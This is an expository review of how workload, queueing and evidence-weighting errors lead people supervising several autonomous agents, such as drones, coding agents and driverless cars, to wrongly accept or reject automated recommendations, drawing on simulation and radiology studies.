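# How overwork makes people who supervise several autonomous agents wrongly reject or accept recommendations

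## What a supervisor of several agents does, and the ways to answer wrongly

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated agents, monitors them and intervenes, instead of operating them directly. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that the person exercises control only intermittently, and so can usually share time between this task and others. This allows one person to supervise several drones, robots or software agents at once. From time to time, each agent sends the supervisor a request, which is a recommendation or proposed action that needs an answer. Requests can overlap, and the supervisor is overworked when they need more time than is available before the answers are due.

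Supervisors can answer wrongly because they are overworked, or because they combine the evidence badly even with plenty of time. Fewer requests or more staff may help a supervisor who is short of time, but will do little for one who trusts the wrong instrument.

### One operator and four vehicles

Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe a test bed built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OPS-USERS, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. It simulates a command centre in which one operator supervises a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. These vehicles search an area for moving targets and track those they find, and the armed drone destroys hostile ones once the operator approves.

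Cummings and Mitchell describe drone control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in the air, the next takes it along its route, and the outermost determines what the mission requires. A person who has to work in the innermost loop has little attention left for the others, so one-to-many control depends on automating that loop fully, and the operator does not fly any of the drones. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, mention lower manpower and training costs as reasons for organisations to want this. OPS-USERS automates so much that its operator cannot give orders to individual vehicles. The operator adds a task to a common list, such as a search of the south-east quadrant, and the vehicles divide the list by a kind of auction. Each vehicle bids according to how much a task would improve the score of its own plan, and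 the highest bidder takes the task.

The work left to the person fits the engineer Thomas Sheridan's five roles, which *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists in order: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The OPS-USERS operator plans where to look, instructs the automation by entering search tasks, monitors the map, intervenes when a schedule looks wrong, and should learn over time which situations the planner handles badly.

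The operator intervenes mostly by responding to a planner, software that schedules the whole team. When the planner finds a schedule that scores at least 5% better than the current one, a button turns green and flashes, and an alert sounds. (*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* describes a version with a 10% margin.) Pressing the button opens a screen with three shapes: grey for the current schedule, green for the proposal, and blue for a working copy that the operator can edit. The fuller the shape, the more ground the vehicles will search and the more tasks they will carry out. The operator can drag a neglected task into the working copy to see whether the planner can fit it in; if fuel or time does not allow it, the task pops out again. The operator then accepts the proposal, accepts the edited version, or cancels and keeps the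 current schedule.

This would not be hard with enough time, but the same person must also classify every newly found target as hostile, friendly or unknown, give it a priority, approve each weapon launch and reply to chat messages from the command centre. The planner can typically produce a new, supposedly better schedule every ten seconds. In their experiment, Cummings and colleagues limited the prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. At the fastest setting, an operator still had only 30 seconds to consider each schedule and do everything else.

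The planner computes much faster than a person, but a person is still needed because the planner ranks schedules by a scoring formula that contains only the variables its designers thought of. If the command centre has just announced that the south-west now matters most, a schedule with a higher score may be the worse one, and the operator would be right to refuse it. A recommendation is correct, whatever its score, if the information available at that moment indicates that following it would serve the mission better than the operator's other options, including keeping the current schedule.

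In the field, people may argue for a long time about whether a plan met that standard. Experimenters avoid the argument by building the right answer into the task. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had participants choose between two unmanned vehicles, one of which an automated aid recommended. Stated weights for travel time, fuel consumption and the risk of discovery determined which vehicle was better. The aid sometimes recommended the right vehicle even though it got its figures wrong. Someone who spots the wrong figures and refuses the vehicle has still turned down a correct recommendation.

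### Consent and veto

Systems differ in what they do when the supervisor doesn't respond. A widely used scale of automation, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, has ten levels, from fully manual operation to a computer that acts without human input. At level 5, called management by consent, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.

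In OPS-USERS, the operator must approve every plan before it reaches the vehicles, and must also approve any decision to fire a weapon. The vehicles can swap tasks among themselves without approval if the swap doesn't affect the quality of the overall plan. Cummings and Mitchell built a different simulation, MAUVE, in which an operator supervises four drones that must strike targets within fixed time windows. In its most automated setting, the software arms and fires the weapons once the conditions for doing so hold, unless the operator objects. A coloured box appears beside the drone's timeline up to thirty seconds beforehand, and the operator must use it to object before the time runs out.

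The choice between these designs usually depends on safety and speed, but it also determines which answer requires effort from the supervisor. If the supervisor does nothing, the action goes ahead under a veto arrangement but not under consent.

### Four answers and a silence

A recommendation is correct or wrong, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it. Two of the four possible outcomes are errors: rejecting a correct recommendation and accepting a wrong one. A fifth outcome, the lapsed request, occurs when a request expires or the supervisor skips it without judging it. Its effect depends on how the system is set up.

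| What the supervisor does | The recommendation was correct | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Correct acceptance | Wrongful acceptance (misuse) |
| Rejects | Wrongful rejection (disuse) | Correct rejection |
| Lets it lapse, consent required | Same effect as a wrongful rejection | Same effect as a correct rejection |
| Lets it lapse, veto arrangement | Same effect as a correct acceptance | Same effect as a wrongful acceptance |

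An edited schedule does not fit neatly into any of the rows, because the operator has rejected the original plan and replaced it with another. The edit is an error only if it made a good plan worse.

The terms in brackets, disuse and misuse, come from the human factors literature, which uses them more loosely than the table does. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes the usual definitions, "underutilization of automation" for disuse and "over-reliance on automation" for misuse. Disuse in that sense includes ignoring an alarm or preferring to run a machine by hand. Gegoff and colleagues narrow the terms to single answers, so that disuse is rejecting correct advice and misuse is accepting incorrect advice. These narrower senses correspond to wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance.

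Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse and misuse as conditional probabilities. Disuse is the probability that the person errs given that the aid was correct, P(error | aid correct), and misuse is the probability that the person errs given that the aid was wrong, P(error | aid wrong). The two therefore have different denominators. Suppose a supervisor answers 200 requests, of which 180 carry correct recommendations and 20 carry wrong ones, and rejects 18 of the correct ones and accepts 5 of the wrong ones. Wrongful rejections outnumber wrongful acceptances by more than three to one, but the disuse rate is 10% and the misuse rate is 25%. By rate, the supervisor is much worse at catching bad advice than at recognising good advice. If a study reports only "errors", or only the share of recommendations that people accepted, readers can't tell which of the two problems it found.

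Lapses make the count even less reliable, because many systems record them as answers. This is easiest to see in software, where the problem has spread because AI agents now carry out long tasks without continuous direction. Google's *FAQ* for its coding agent Jules tells users they can submit a task, do something else, and return when the agent has finished. Anyone who does this with several tasks at once is in much the same position as the drone operator.

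Tools for releasing software already had rules for unanswered approval requests. According to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*, a release stops if nobody approves or rejects it within seven days, just as if someone had rejected it. In Codefresh, a configuration file sets the outcome, and the example in *Approval step* denies the request after two hours without an answer.

A lapse after seven days suggests neglect more than overwork, but a lapse after fifteen seconds does not. In an undated thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user describes telling the editor's agent to draw up a plan first and then switching to another task. The agent's request to enter planning mode expired, and the user came back to find that the agent had recorded a rejection of the planning they had asked for. According to a reply in the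 thread, such requests expire after fifteen seconds, and if one expires while the user is in another program, the software tells the agent that the user said no.

Jules has the opposite default to Cursor. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that Jules shows its plan before writing any code, but if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan. It adds that there is no need to "babysit". Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a second agent that reviews plans which go ahead without human intervention. A supervisor who was away from their desk would therefore leave a rejection on record in Cursor and an approval in Jules, and neither record would reflect their judgement.

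If 12 of the 18 wrongful rejections in the earlier example were really requests that expired unseen, the supervisor rejected six of the 168 correct recommendations that got an answer, which is under 4% instead of 10%. The 12 lapses may have done just as much damage, and overwork may well have caused them, but they are not misjudgements, because nobody judged those requests.

A request can also do harm before it lapses. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests caused a backlog that delayed some answers. InsideEVs reported that cars froze while they waited, and Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power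 outage*, described videos of several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's account does not mention staff giving wrong answers, but the delay alone added to the congestion, because a car that waits in the road for confirmation is in effect behaving as if the answer were no.

### Two operators who reject the same plan

The claim examined here is that supervisors wrongly reject some recommendations even though they have the evidence and could judge it correctly with more time. This claim covers only rejections that a supervisor actually gave, not lapses.

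Two hypothetical operators sit at separate OPS-USERS consoles. On both screens, the planner proposes the same new schedule, which drops a search of an empty corner of the map to keep a hostile target under observation. The plan is good, and both operators have the information to see that. When the alert sounds at the first console, the other three vehicles are already waiting. One drone has found something that needs classifying, the boat has found something else, and the armed drone needs a launch decision. The operator opens the comparison screen, sees that the current schedule is at least tolerable, and cancels after two seconds to get to the launch. The second operator, who has nothing else to deal with, studies the proposal for a minute and a half, gives a doubtful radar return far too much weight, concludes that the target has moved, and also cancels.

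In the logs, both operators refused a correct recommendation. More time would have changed only the hurried operator's answer. With another minute and no queue, that operator would have compared the shapes, remembered the target and accepted. The unhurried operator had already used all the time the decision seemed to need and would have kept trusting the same radar return.

The hurried operator was not necessarily foolish. With a launch decision pending, the schedule may have deserved only two seconds, and a sensible policy for the whole queue can still produce a wrong answer to one request. The two cases can also overlap, since a person in a hurry may also misread the radar. But the hurried operator could have cleared the screen just as fast by accepting. That would have been right this time, though the same habit would have led the operator to wrongly accept a bad plan. Lack of time explains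 why the operator did not look properly, but something else has to explain why the operator rejected the schedule instead of accepting it.

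## Overwork as a measurable quantity: utilisation, waiting time and the number of agents

Whether an operator lacked time depends on how often requests arrived, how long each took to answer and when the answers were due. Logs can provide the arrival times and deadlines, and a good estimate of the answering times. The operator's own impression is less reliable, because people can feel overworked when they have time to spare, and can miss deadlines they never noticed.

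### Demand, strain, hurry and tiredness

People use "overworked" loosely for at least four conditions, each of which can occur without the other three.

Taskload means the demands the job makes on the supervisor, such as the number of agents and the rate of requests. If a supervisor watches twelve delivery drones and each requests a two-second confirmation every two minutes, the taskload is high. But the answers fill only 12 seconds of each minute, and a practised, rested person will hardly notice the effort.

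Workload is the effort the person needs to meet those demands. A supervisor with one agent, one difficult plan to judge and no deadline has almost no taskload, but may still have to think very hard.

A person is under time pressure when they have less time to make a decision than they would take unhurried. A coding agent might ask its user only one question all afternoon, but allow fifteen seconds for a decision that needs thirty. Strictly speaking, the user is overworked for those fifteen seconds, even though the afternoon as a whole is easy.

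*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Christin Hart, 2010) attributes fatigue, a loss of alertness, mainly to chronic lack of sleep. A supervisor who begins a quiet shift after a sleepless night is tired before the first request comes in. A quiet shift can also make fatigue worse. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes military drone missions as often so monotonous that operators become fatigued, bored and distractible.

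### What the NASA-TLX measures and misses

Researchers usually measure workload by asking people about it, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Sandra Hart, one of the index's two developers, defines workload in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) as the cost to the operator of accomplishing what the mission requires. Respondents rate the mental, physical and temporal demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also go through all fifteen pairs of these six scales and pick from each the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a scale is picked is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers now skip the weights and average the ratings.

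The NASA-TLX's temporal demand scale comes closest to overwork, since it measures how much time pressure the person felt from the pace of the tasks. But it carries at most a third of the weight in the overall score, because a scale can be chosen in at most five of the fifteen comparisons. An operator who rated temporal demand at 100 and everything else at 0 would score at most 33, which is below the average of 42 in a review of 556 papers cited in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025). Such extreme ratings are unlikely, but a study that reports only the overall score can easily hide a severe shortage of time.

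People also normally fill in the questionnaire only once, after the task, and a single number cannot separate ten frantic minutes from a steadily busy hour. The ratings don't track performance reliably either. Sandra Hart points out that people may perform well while under unacceptable strain, and that a watch-keeping task that looks undemanding can get very high workload ratings because it is so boring. Hart also thought researchers were a long way from finding a "redline", a score above which workload is too high in any job. Babaei and colleagues compared the NASA-TLX with a newer questionnaire that asks about separate mental resources, such as short-term memory and hearing. The two should agree if both measure workload, but the study found little evidence that they did.

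Utilisation is the share of the supervisor's time taken up by answering requests, and it is measured by timing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that in several studies operators did significantly worse once utilisation passed 70%. The remaining 30% may not be free time, because researchers often leave monitoring, such as watching the map, out of utilisation. Requests can also arrive while the supervisor is still answering another.

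### From one agent to several

Roboticists wanted to know how many machines one person could handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave the name fan-out to the number of robots that one user can operate at once. In the definitions of Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle is expected to keep performing acceptably without the operator. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs, on average, to restore or maintain its performance. Fan-out (FO) is then

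FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an agent works alone for 520 seconds after each answer from its operator, and each answer takes the operator 80 seconds. While the agent works, the operator has time to answer 520 / 80 = 6.5 other agents. Adding the first agent gives a fan-out of 7.5. Fan-out is the number of agents at which the operator has no free time, so utilisation is 100%.

This works only if each agent needs help at the exact moment when the operator finishes with the last one. Independent agents don't take turns, and a person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so some will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of waiting. A vehicle waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what is wrong and gives an order. It may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another vehicle. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation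 awareness, the running grasp of what is going on, and doesn't realise that it needs anything. They write the last two as WTQ and WTSA, and add up every occurrence of each:

WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The interaction wait has no separate term because IT already includes it. If each agent in the example waits 40 seconds in the queue and another 40 because the operator hasn't noticed it, the estimate falls from 7.5 to 520 / 160 + 1 = 4.25. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a particular person will manage.

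Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in MAUVE, their simulation of four strike drones. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13. The interaction wait averaged 81.5 seconds, the queueing wait 35 seconds, and the wait caused by lost awareness 264 seconds. Waits caused by lost awareness made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. It fell least in the most automated setting, the veto arrangement.

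A count of busy minutes would therefore miss the largest delay, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded lost awareness only when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing else. More replanning events still made it worse, so it did depend on load. One version of the software highlighted future bottlenecks and suggested how to avoid them, but its users became fixated on perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and ended up with longer queues. Only three people used each level of automation, so the exact percentages deserve little confidence. The experiment also did not measure how often operators wrongly accepted or rejected a recommendation, only delay.

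### A queue with one operator

Averages conceal how quickly a queue can get out of hand. Suppose that each agent sends a request every 600 seconds on average, at random moments, and that an answer takes 80 seconds on average, close to the interaction time in MAUVE. Each agent then adds 80 / 600, or about 13%, to the operator's utilisation. Queueing theorists call the simplest random queue with one server M/M/1. In it, the mean wait before the operator turns to a request is

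W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the mean answer time and ρ the utilisation. The share of requests that wait longer than a time t is ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t / S).

| Agents | Utilisation | Mean wait | Share waiting over 300 s | Share lapsing if requests expire at 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 53 s | 4% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 320 s | 38% | 11% |
| 7 | 0.93 | 1,120 s | 73% | 15% |

Going from three agents to six doubles the work but multiplies the mean wait by six. Adding a seventh increases the work by a sixth and more than triples the wait. An operator needs spare time to clear the backlogs that random arrivals cause, and this falls from 20% with six agents to under 7% with seven. Eight agents would bring 640 seconds of work every 600 seconds, so the queue would grow throughout the shift. Seven agents would seem manageable from fan-out alone, since the limit is 7.5.

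The last column is lower than the one before it because an expired request leaves the queue without taking any of the operator's time, so the requests behind it move up. With seven agents, 15% of requests still expire, which is a large share. If the agents send 200 requests, 180 of them with correct recommendations, about 30 will expire, including about 27 correct ones. Where the system requires consent, those 27 recommendations are not carried out, even though no one has judged them.

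The waits in the example depend partly on how much the answer times are assumed to vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who review the output of AI systems, and its formula multiplies the wait above by (1 + c²) / 2, where c is the standard deviation of the answer times divided by their mean. In an M/M/1 queue c is 1, so the factor is also 1. In MAUVE the standard deviation of the interaction time was 57.6 seconds, which makes c about 0.7 and cuts the wait with seven agents from 1,120 to about 840 seconds. Arrivals may also be less independent than assumed in the example. The San Francisco power cut led many Waymo cars to ask for confirmation at about the same time, and a burst like that causes longer waits than the average arrival rate would suggest.

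The results depend even more on the assumption that agents keep sending requests while they wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that have paused, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a customer may combine two discounts. An agent that has stopped cannot add to the queue. If all seven agents stop until they get their answers, and work alone for 520 seconds on average before asking again, utilisation drops to 78% and the mean wait to a little under two minutes. About 11% of requests wait longer than 300 seconds, instead of 73%, but the agents stand idle while they wait. In the paper's model, an agent can also get on with other parts of its task, or look for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds one, which would shorten the queue further.

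Other omissions also make the example too optimistic. Crandall and colleagues argue that average neglect and interaction times are too coarse to predict how a team will behave, and they separately model the time an operator takes to get oriented and choose the next vehicle. If that takes ten seconds per request, on top of the 80 seconds already counted, seven agents need 105% of the operator's time.

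The operator can also respond to the queue by answering faster. With seven agents, cutting the average answer time from 80 seconds to 60 reduces the mean wait from 1,120 seconds to 140, so even a conscientious supervisor has a reason to hurry. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo, the rational response to congestion is to check fewer AI outputs and let more through unexamined, which would produce wrongful acceptances. They derived this result from the model rather than from observing real reviewers, and hurried people could lean towards rejection if unexamined outputs were rejected by default.

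Sharing a queue among several operators changes the figures again. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated such teams and found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. This fits with the steep rise in waiting time as utilisation nears 100%.

### Too little to do

Giving each supervisor very few agents would be safest if overwork were the only danger. Christin Hart tested something close to this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using a version of OPS-USERS in which almost nothing happened. The vehicles moved at a tenth of their usual speed. The map hid four targets, and only one more became discoverable each hour. The planner prompted participants for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Sessions lasted four hours, with three participants to a room and snacks, magazines, phones and the internet as distractions. Thirty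 of the 39 people tested provided complete data.

The mission required participants to be busy for 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes, but they were busy for 11.4%, or about 27 minutes. They spent the extra time replanning without a prompt, adding searches and editing targets they had already classified. The group with prompts every 10 minutes had more compulsory work than the others, but total utilisation was about the same in all three groups. Hart concludes that people are uncomfortable with so little work and look for more. A $250 prize for the best performer may also have encouraged them.

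Observed utilisation can thus be six times what the job demands, so anyone looking for overwork in a log has to separate compulsory requests from work that operators created. People with higher utilisation did better at finding and destroying targets, but their interventions interfered with the automation that tracked the targets. The extra work did not keep participants attentive. On average, they gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the session and were completely distracted for 44%. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* reports that participants became less able to keep their attention on the task over the four hours, although their reaction times generally fell.

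Many researchers expect people to perform worse when their workload is very low or very high, so that a graph of performance against workload would look like an upside-down U. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, express the usual view that people with very little to do become onlookers who are slow to step in, while too much work exceeds their mental capacity. The idea comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which was about arousal, and later writers replaced arousal with workload.

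The evidence for the low end of the curve is weak. Christin Hart set out to test it, but all three groups drifted to the same utilisation, so the experiment could neither confirm nor refute the curve. The bored participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people who had used a busier version of the simulation. Hart also cites a study of American air traffic controllers in which a high percentage of errors caused by poor planning or lapses of attention occurred in simple traffic. But controllers may spend most of their hours with simple traffic, in which case most errors would occur then even if the risk per hour were no higher.

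Babaei and colleagues object to the curve as a whole. Doing badly can make a task feel harder, so when poor performance occurs alongside high workload ratings, it is unclear which caused the other. People also adapt to heavy demands by trying harder or lowering their goals, and performance can hold up for some time while the strain grows. Workload is also not necessarily a single quantity. Two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a listening task do, even if the total effort is the same.

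These objections also apply at high utilisation, but the argument that operators are overworked there does not depend on the curve. If seven agents need 105% of an operator's time, some requests will go unanswered however the operator feels. At 11% utilisation, an operator who rejects a good plan almost certainly had time to judge it, unless the request expired within seconds or arrived in a burst that is not visible in the four-hour average. The error may come from boredom or from a mistake in weighing the evidence.

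## Errors in combining evidence, which occur without any hurry

An operator with no other tasks can still cancel a good plan, as the operator who trusted a doubtful radar return did. That operator made an error in information integration, which means combining one's own evidence with a recommendation into one judgement, weighting each by its reliability. Probability theory prescribes the correct combined judgement, so researchers can measure how far people depart from it.

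### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose the plan is good only if the target has stayed where it was, and the radar makes it three times as likely that the target has moved as that it has stayed. The operator's own evidence then gives the plan odds of 1 to 3. The planner, which picks the better of two schedules 90% of the time regardless of which one is better, recommends the plan. This recommendation is nine times as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad. Using Bayes' rule for revising odds in light of new evidence, the operator multiplies the two figures to get 1/3 × 9 = 3. The combined odds are 3 to 1 in favour, a probability of 75%, so the operator should accept the plan.

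Researchers usually take logarithms, so that the evidence adds up instead of multiplying and each part can have its own weight:

log-odds of the judgement = d × log-odds from own evidence + b × log-odds from the recommendation

For an ideal judge, b and d are both 1, so the sum in the example is −1.10 + 2.20 = 1.10, the logarithm of 3. If the operator gives the planner less than half the correct weight (b below 0.5), the sum turns negative and the operator refuses a plan that is probably good. The operator also refuses it if they give the planner full weight but treat the radar as more than twice as strong as it is (d above 2).

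Even a supervisor who weighs evidence perfectly makes mistakes. Of the plans accepted at odds of 3 to 1 that they are good, a quarter will be bad. Rejecting a plan at those odds can also be sensible, if carrying out a bad plan does more than three times as much harm as missing a good one. A single wrongful rejection therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor weighed the evidence badly, and researchers have to look for a pattern over many cases.

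Adding the log-odds is correct only if the two sources are independent, in the sense that they share no information beyond whether the plan is good. If the planner's 9 to 1 already takes the same radar reading into account, the right odds are 9 to 1, and an operator who adds the radar again counts it twice. With a radar reading of 1 to 3, this only makes the operator less confident than they should be. With a reading of 1 to 12, the double count would give 3 to 4, and the operator would refuse a plan that deserved odds of 9 to 1. But if the planner used only evidence that the operator had already weighed in full, its recommendation would add nothing, the odds would stay at 1 to 3, and the operator would be right to refuse.

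### Radiologists who discounted an accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared 227 professional radiologists with this benchmark. The radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays alone, and others with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, or with both. They estimated the probability that each condition was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had read the same cases served as the right answer, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

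The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. Seeing the AI's estimates shrank the average gap between those and their own by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them slightly more accurate, which suggests that they could use extra information.

To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists judge the same cases with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists read 60 cases four times each, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists' own evidence had a weight of 0.87 and the AI's had a weight of 0.26. At a weight of 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by nine multiplies them by less than two. In the radar example, an operator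 with the same weights would put the odds at about 2 to 3 and refuse the plan.

The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent source, although both assessments were based on the same X-ray. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas the benchmark would have lowered them. In about a fifth of all cases, neglecting this overlap implied adjusting in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that discounting the AI cannot do harm by itself if people weigh their own evidence correctly, because they still move in the right direction, though not far enough. Neglecting the overlap can do harm, and it explains why the radiologists became less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

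The experiment measured how far the radiologists' estimates were from the specialists' verdict, and how often their follow-up decisions were wrong in either direction. It did not count wrongful rejections, because nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation. The radiologists gave the AI little weight, which implies that they would often reject good advice that contradicted their own reading. Neglecting overlap has a less predictable effect, but when the AI was unsure, it made them more inclined to believe findings they should have doubted.

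Lack of time probably doesn't explain these errors. The radiologists had no queue or time limit and spent an average of 167 seconds on a case, and the AI slowed them by only 4%. Most of them worked at a piece rate, which gave them a reason to hurry. But the 33 unpaid radiologists, who read each case four times, averaged 166 seconds, compared with 173 and 155 in the two paid groups. An accuracy bonus offered to some of the paid radiologists made no significant difference either. Agarwal and colleagues did not vary the time available, so they cannot rule out that slower reading would have improved how the radiologists weighted the evidence.

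Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring contrasts the radiologists with fact-checkers in another experiment. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that put the chance of a statement being true at 95%, and when the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own evidence, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right but discounted the AI. In the formula, the fact-checkers' d was too high and the radiologists' b was too low.

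### Showing people how the aid reached its advice

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia studies the problem by changing what people see of the aid's reasoning. Most of its experiments use the two-vehicle task of Gegoff and colleagues. A map shows each vehicle's figures for time, fuel and risk of discovery, and hazards, such as rain, that raise or lower those figures. The sparser displays show how the aid ranked the importance of the three figures and, in some versions, its final scores. The fuller display adds bar charts of the calculation, with a symbol for every hazard the aid took into account and the amount it added or subtracted. If the aid overlooked the rain, the rain symbol is missing from the chart. Researchers call this kind of explanation transparency.

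In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions each, with a limit of 25 seconds per mission and an aid that was right 75% of the time. Gegoff and colleagues tested 193 participants on 120 missions each, with a limit of 60 seconds per mission. Their aid was right about its figures and its choice on either 65% or 90% of missions.

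| | Tatasciore, sparser display | Tatasciore, fuller display | Gegoff, sparser display | Gegoff, fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Wrong advice refused | 72% | 73% | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Mean time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload rating | 4.5 of 10 | 4.2 of 10 | 57.6 of 100 | 53.0 of 100 |

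In both experiments, the fuller display helped people accept good advice but had no measurable effect on their ability to catch bad advice. The first row measures wrongful rejection only approximately. Tatasciore and colleagues counted a mission that ran out of time as a wrong answer, so some of the 14% and 9% of correct recommendations that participants did not accept may have timed out rather than been rejected. Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant had also judged correctly whether the aid's figures were accurate.

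In the Tatasciore experiment, students using the sparser display, which did not show the aid's reasoning, answered 82.5% of missions correctly, as calculated from the acceptance and refusal rates. The same students had scored about 83% in practice without any aid. The comparison is rough, since they had just learned the task and had only 20 practice missions, but it suggests that an aid that was right three times out of four hardly helped them. The fuller display raised the figure to 86.5%.

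Participants in the Gegoff experiment who had the sparser display made less use of correct advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. The fuller display removed that difference. Both results fit the benchmark, because an aid's record is a good guide to how much weight to give its advice when nothing else is known, but matters less to someone who can see that its calculations are right this time. However, people with the fuller display were still more likely to accept wrong advice from the more reliable aid. They rejected 65% of its wrong advice, compared with 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid.

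People do adjust the weight they give an aid's advice when it comes with a confidence rating. In the Tatasciore experiment, half of the students saw advice labelled "highly" confident, which was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat" confident, which was right 60% of the time. Under the benchmark, these labels correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. With the lower label, the students accepted 87% of correct advice instead of 91%, and refused 74% of wrong advice instead of 64%. This adjustment was in the right direction, but the loss on correct advice offset the gain on wrong advice, and overall the students did no better than those who saw no labels.

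### Better judgement or quicker work?

The map showed everything participants needed to work out the better vehicle, whichever display they had. Those who refused correct advice with the sparser display had trouble relating the recommendation to that evidence, and refused less often once they could see the connection. The gain from better explanation therefore points to a problem with integrating evidence, not a lack of it.

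But the fuller display also saved between 1 and 4.5 seconds per correct decision. People who have to add up three hazards by hand may give up or run out of time, so a chart that does the sums would help them even if they weighted the hazards perfectly. The average times were well below the limits, but they cover only correct decisions, and the wrong decisions may have been the ones that took too long.

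A further experiment makes it less likely that time-saving is the cause. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students no explanation, a moderate one or a full one, and each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and cut the time for a correct decision from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds, without affecting workload. When there was a recommendation, students with an explanation were more accurate than those without, but took longer. They had up to 60 seconds in every condition, so the explanation did not help by relieving time pressure. Workload was highest with the moderate explanation, at 59 out of 100, compared with 53 for the full one and 51 for none.

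The same charts did not significantly improve accuracy when students had no recommendation. The charts seem to have helped students judge the advice more than the vehicles, which fits the idea that students had trouble combining evidence. However, a direct test found no significant difference between how much the charts helped with a recommendation and without one, which weakens this evidence.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the aid was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. This did not improve their accuracy, whereas a fuller explanation improved accuracy and shortened decisions. People who were merely careless or rushing should have gained something from the instruction, although it is not the same as a longer deadline.

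Poor explanation and lack of time look like separate sources of error. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter limit made participants less accurate and increased their workload. The fuller explanation made them more accurate but did not cancel the effect of time pressure, as it should have if explanations worked mainly by saving time. However, 12 seconds may also be too short to read an explanation properly.

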